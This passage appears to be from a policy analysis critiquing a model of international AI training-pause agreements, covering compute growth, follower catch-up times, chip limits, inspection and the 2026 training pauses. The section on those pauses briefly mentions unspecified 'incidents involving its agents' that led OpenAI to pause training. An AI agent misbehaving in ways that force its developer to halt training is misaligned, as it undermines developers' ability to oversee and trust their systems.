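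Other inputs affect how long an agreement lasts just as much. Halving the cost of monitoring makes it last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months barely changes the result.

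The model also assumes that a government loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's old level, but the leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and still completes its takeoff first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The result therefore applies to cases where even a temporary lead is dangerous, such as when a country could use it to attack.

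Gan's compute growth rate is constant too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Gan puts the last supportable date at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. Refitting Gan's equations to the same takeoff length and catch-up time, but with compute doubling every nine months, moves that date to about month 27.

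A long pause might itself slow compute growth. According to Fakti.bg, Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers are planning around orders from the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If those customers stopped training larger models for years, they might order fewer chips, unless demand from their own users made up the difference. Gan acknowledges that pacing AI can change investment, but his model leaves out this effect.

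### Unequal growth between companies and countries

Gan's baseline gives the leader and the follower the same growth in compute, but the company behind may grow faster. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Spending that grows 4x a year doubles every six months, so Gan's rate is reasonable for a fast-growing company but too high for the industry as a whole.

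The difference between countries is much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's view that the gap is narrowing but will not close this decade, and that China is short of chips rather than electricity.

Horinger's capacity has also grown in steps. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images to estimate when each building began operating. Capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

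| Date | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |

Capacity at the site was flat for most of a year and then quadrupled within a few months. If a follower's total compute did the same during a pause, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to roughly 8.6 almost at once. On Gan's smooth curve, the same fall takes a year. A country's total compute would grow less abruptly than one site's, because its data centres don't all open at the same time.

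Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73x in 2026 to 11x in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3x to 9x. On this forecast, the compute gap will shrink much less than the memory gap.

National compute totals allow a rough test of Gan's follower. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China's access to compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, close to one doubling a year. The United States has about 16 times as much training compute, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

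The lag is close to Gan's, but the other two figures differ from his baseline. Research capacity scales with the square root of compute, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have about a quarter of the leader's research capacity. In Gan's calibration, the follower has only 0.13 of the leader's capacity. The table shows how long the agreement lasts for different values. Gan calculated the dates for six-month doubling, and the dates for yearly doubling follow from his equations.

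| Follower's research capacity relative to the leader's | Its compute doubles every 6 months | Its compute doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Month 18.9 | Beyond the 36-month pause |
| 0.27 | Month 8.0 | About month 20 |

A stronger follower shortens the agreement and slower growth lengthens it by almost the same amount, so the Chinese figures happen to give a date close to Gan's even though both inputs differ.

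In the second row, diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, down from 81%. The limited evidence fits the lower figure slightly better. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites the Institute for Progress as finding that a 16x compute advantage would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distilling American models recovers roughly half of that lead. This suggests that China's own research contributes more than Gan assumed, although the share of the lead recovered is not the same quantity as Gan's diffusion share.

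Slower growth in the follower's compute also doesn't protect the follower from cheating by the leader. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that time instead shrinks as the leader's compute grows, and a year's progress at the initial pace would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. Inspectors would then have to watch the leader most closely.

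### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some training in August and September 2026 while the supply of chips kept growing. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, after more incidents involving its agents, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

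Nvidia's revenue rose from $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July to at least $107.6 billion in the next quarter, which included both months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter as in the second. A building that nearly doubled the capacity of the Horinger site was operating by 18 August, the day of OpenAI's announcement.

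These figures support Gan's assumption that compute keeps growing when training stops, but only for short pauses that the companies chose themselves. Chipmakers had taken many of the orders long before the pauses, which nobody expected to last for years. By mid-November Epoch AI had already tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Limiting chips as well

One reply to Gan is that an agreement could also restrict compute. If the follower's compute stopped growing, his equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause. A partial limit that halved the growth of the follower's research capacity would raise the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 and make it fall more slowly afterwards.

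Limiting diffusion has a larger immediate effect. If better security at the leader's laboratories halved the diffusion rate, the initial catch-up time would rise to 14.9 months. Gan doesn't include the cost or feasibility of any of these measures.

A freeze on chips would be expensive because the same hardware serves customers, who use 45% of compute in the model. An agreement could exempt chips used for inference, but a developer can move compute from customers to research. TechNode (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and has no current plans to use them for training. Under an agreement, inspectors would have to check that such a cluster was used only for its stated purpose.

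Inspectors would probably count chips during a pause. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040 requires both sides to declare their compute and confine training to audited clusters. Keeping total compute fixed is harder than counting chips. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion in chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, and ServerNews reports that Chinese access to foreign cloud computing could grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

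The same figures suggest that the United States could slow the growth of China's compute, since American-designed chips will account for about 65% of it in 2027. But China would have little reason to accept a limit that applied only to one side. A limit on chips also wouldn't stop algorithms from becoming more efficient, and published research could continue to reduce the compute needed for a secret programme.

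### Whether stored-up compute would cause a jump

In Gan's equations, if a leader pauses for three years, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months takes 3.6 months after it restarts. No real pause has tested this. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was far too short to test it, because even compute that quadruples every year grows only about 5% in two weeks.

The size of the jump depends on how well extra chips can replace time. The square root allows for some diminishing returns, but at the same rate whether compute grows fourfold or 64-fold. Some research has to happen in sequence because one experiment often determines the next. Waiting for results would make progress in the first months after a restart slower than the model predicts. But AI systems available during a pause could help developers plan experiments, so that they could use the extra chips as soon as the pause ends.

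The model's step hazard also depends on how much capability a developer gains, not how quickly, so a fast climb is no more dangerous than a slow one except that it leaves less time for safety research. In practice, a developer that passed through the same stages in 3.6 months would have less time to notice a problem with one model before training the next. If speed adds danger in this way, a 36-month pause with growing compute would leave a higher risk than Gan's 2.3%, and limiting chips during the pause would be more valuable than it is in his model.
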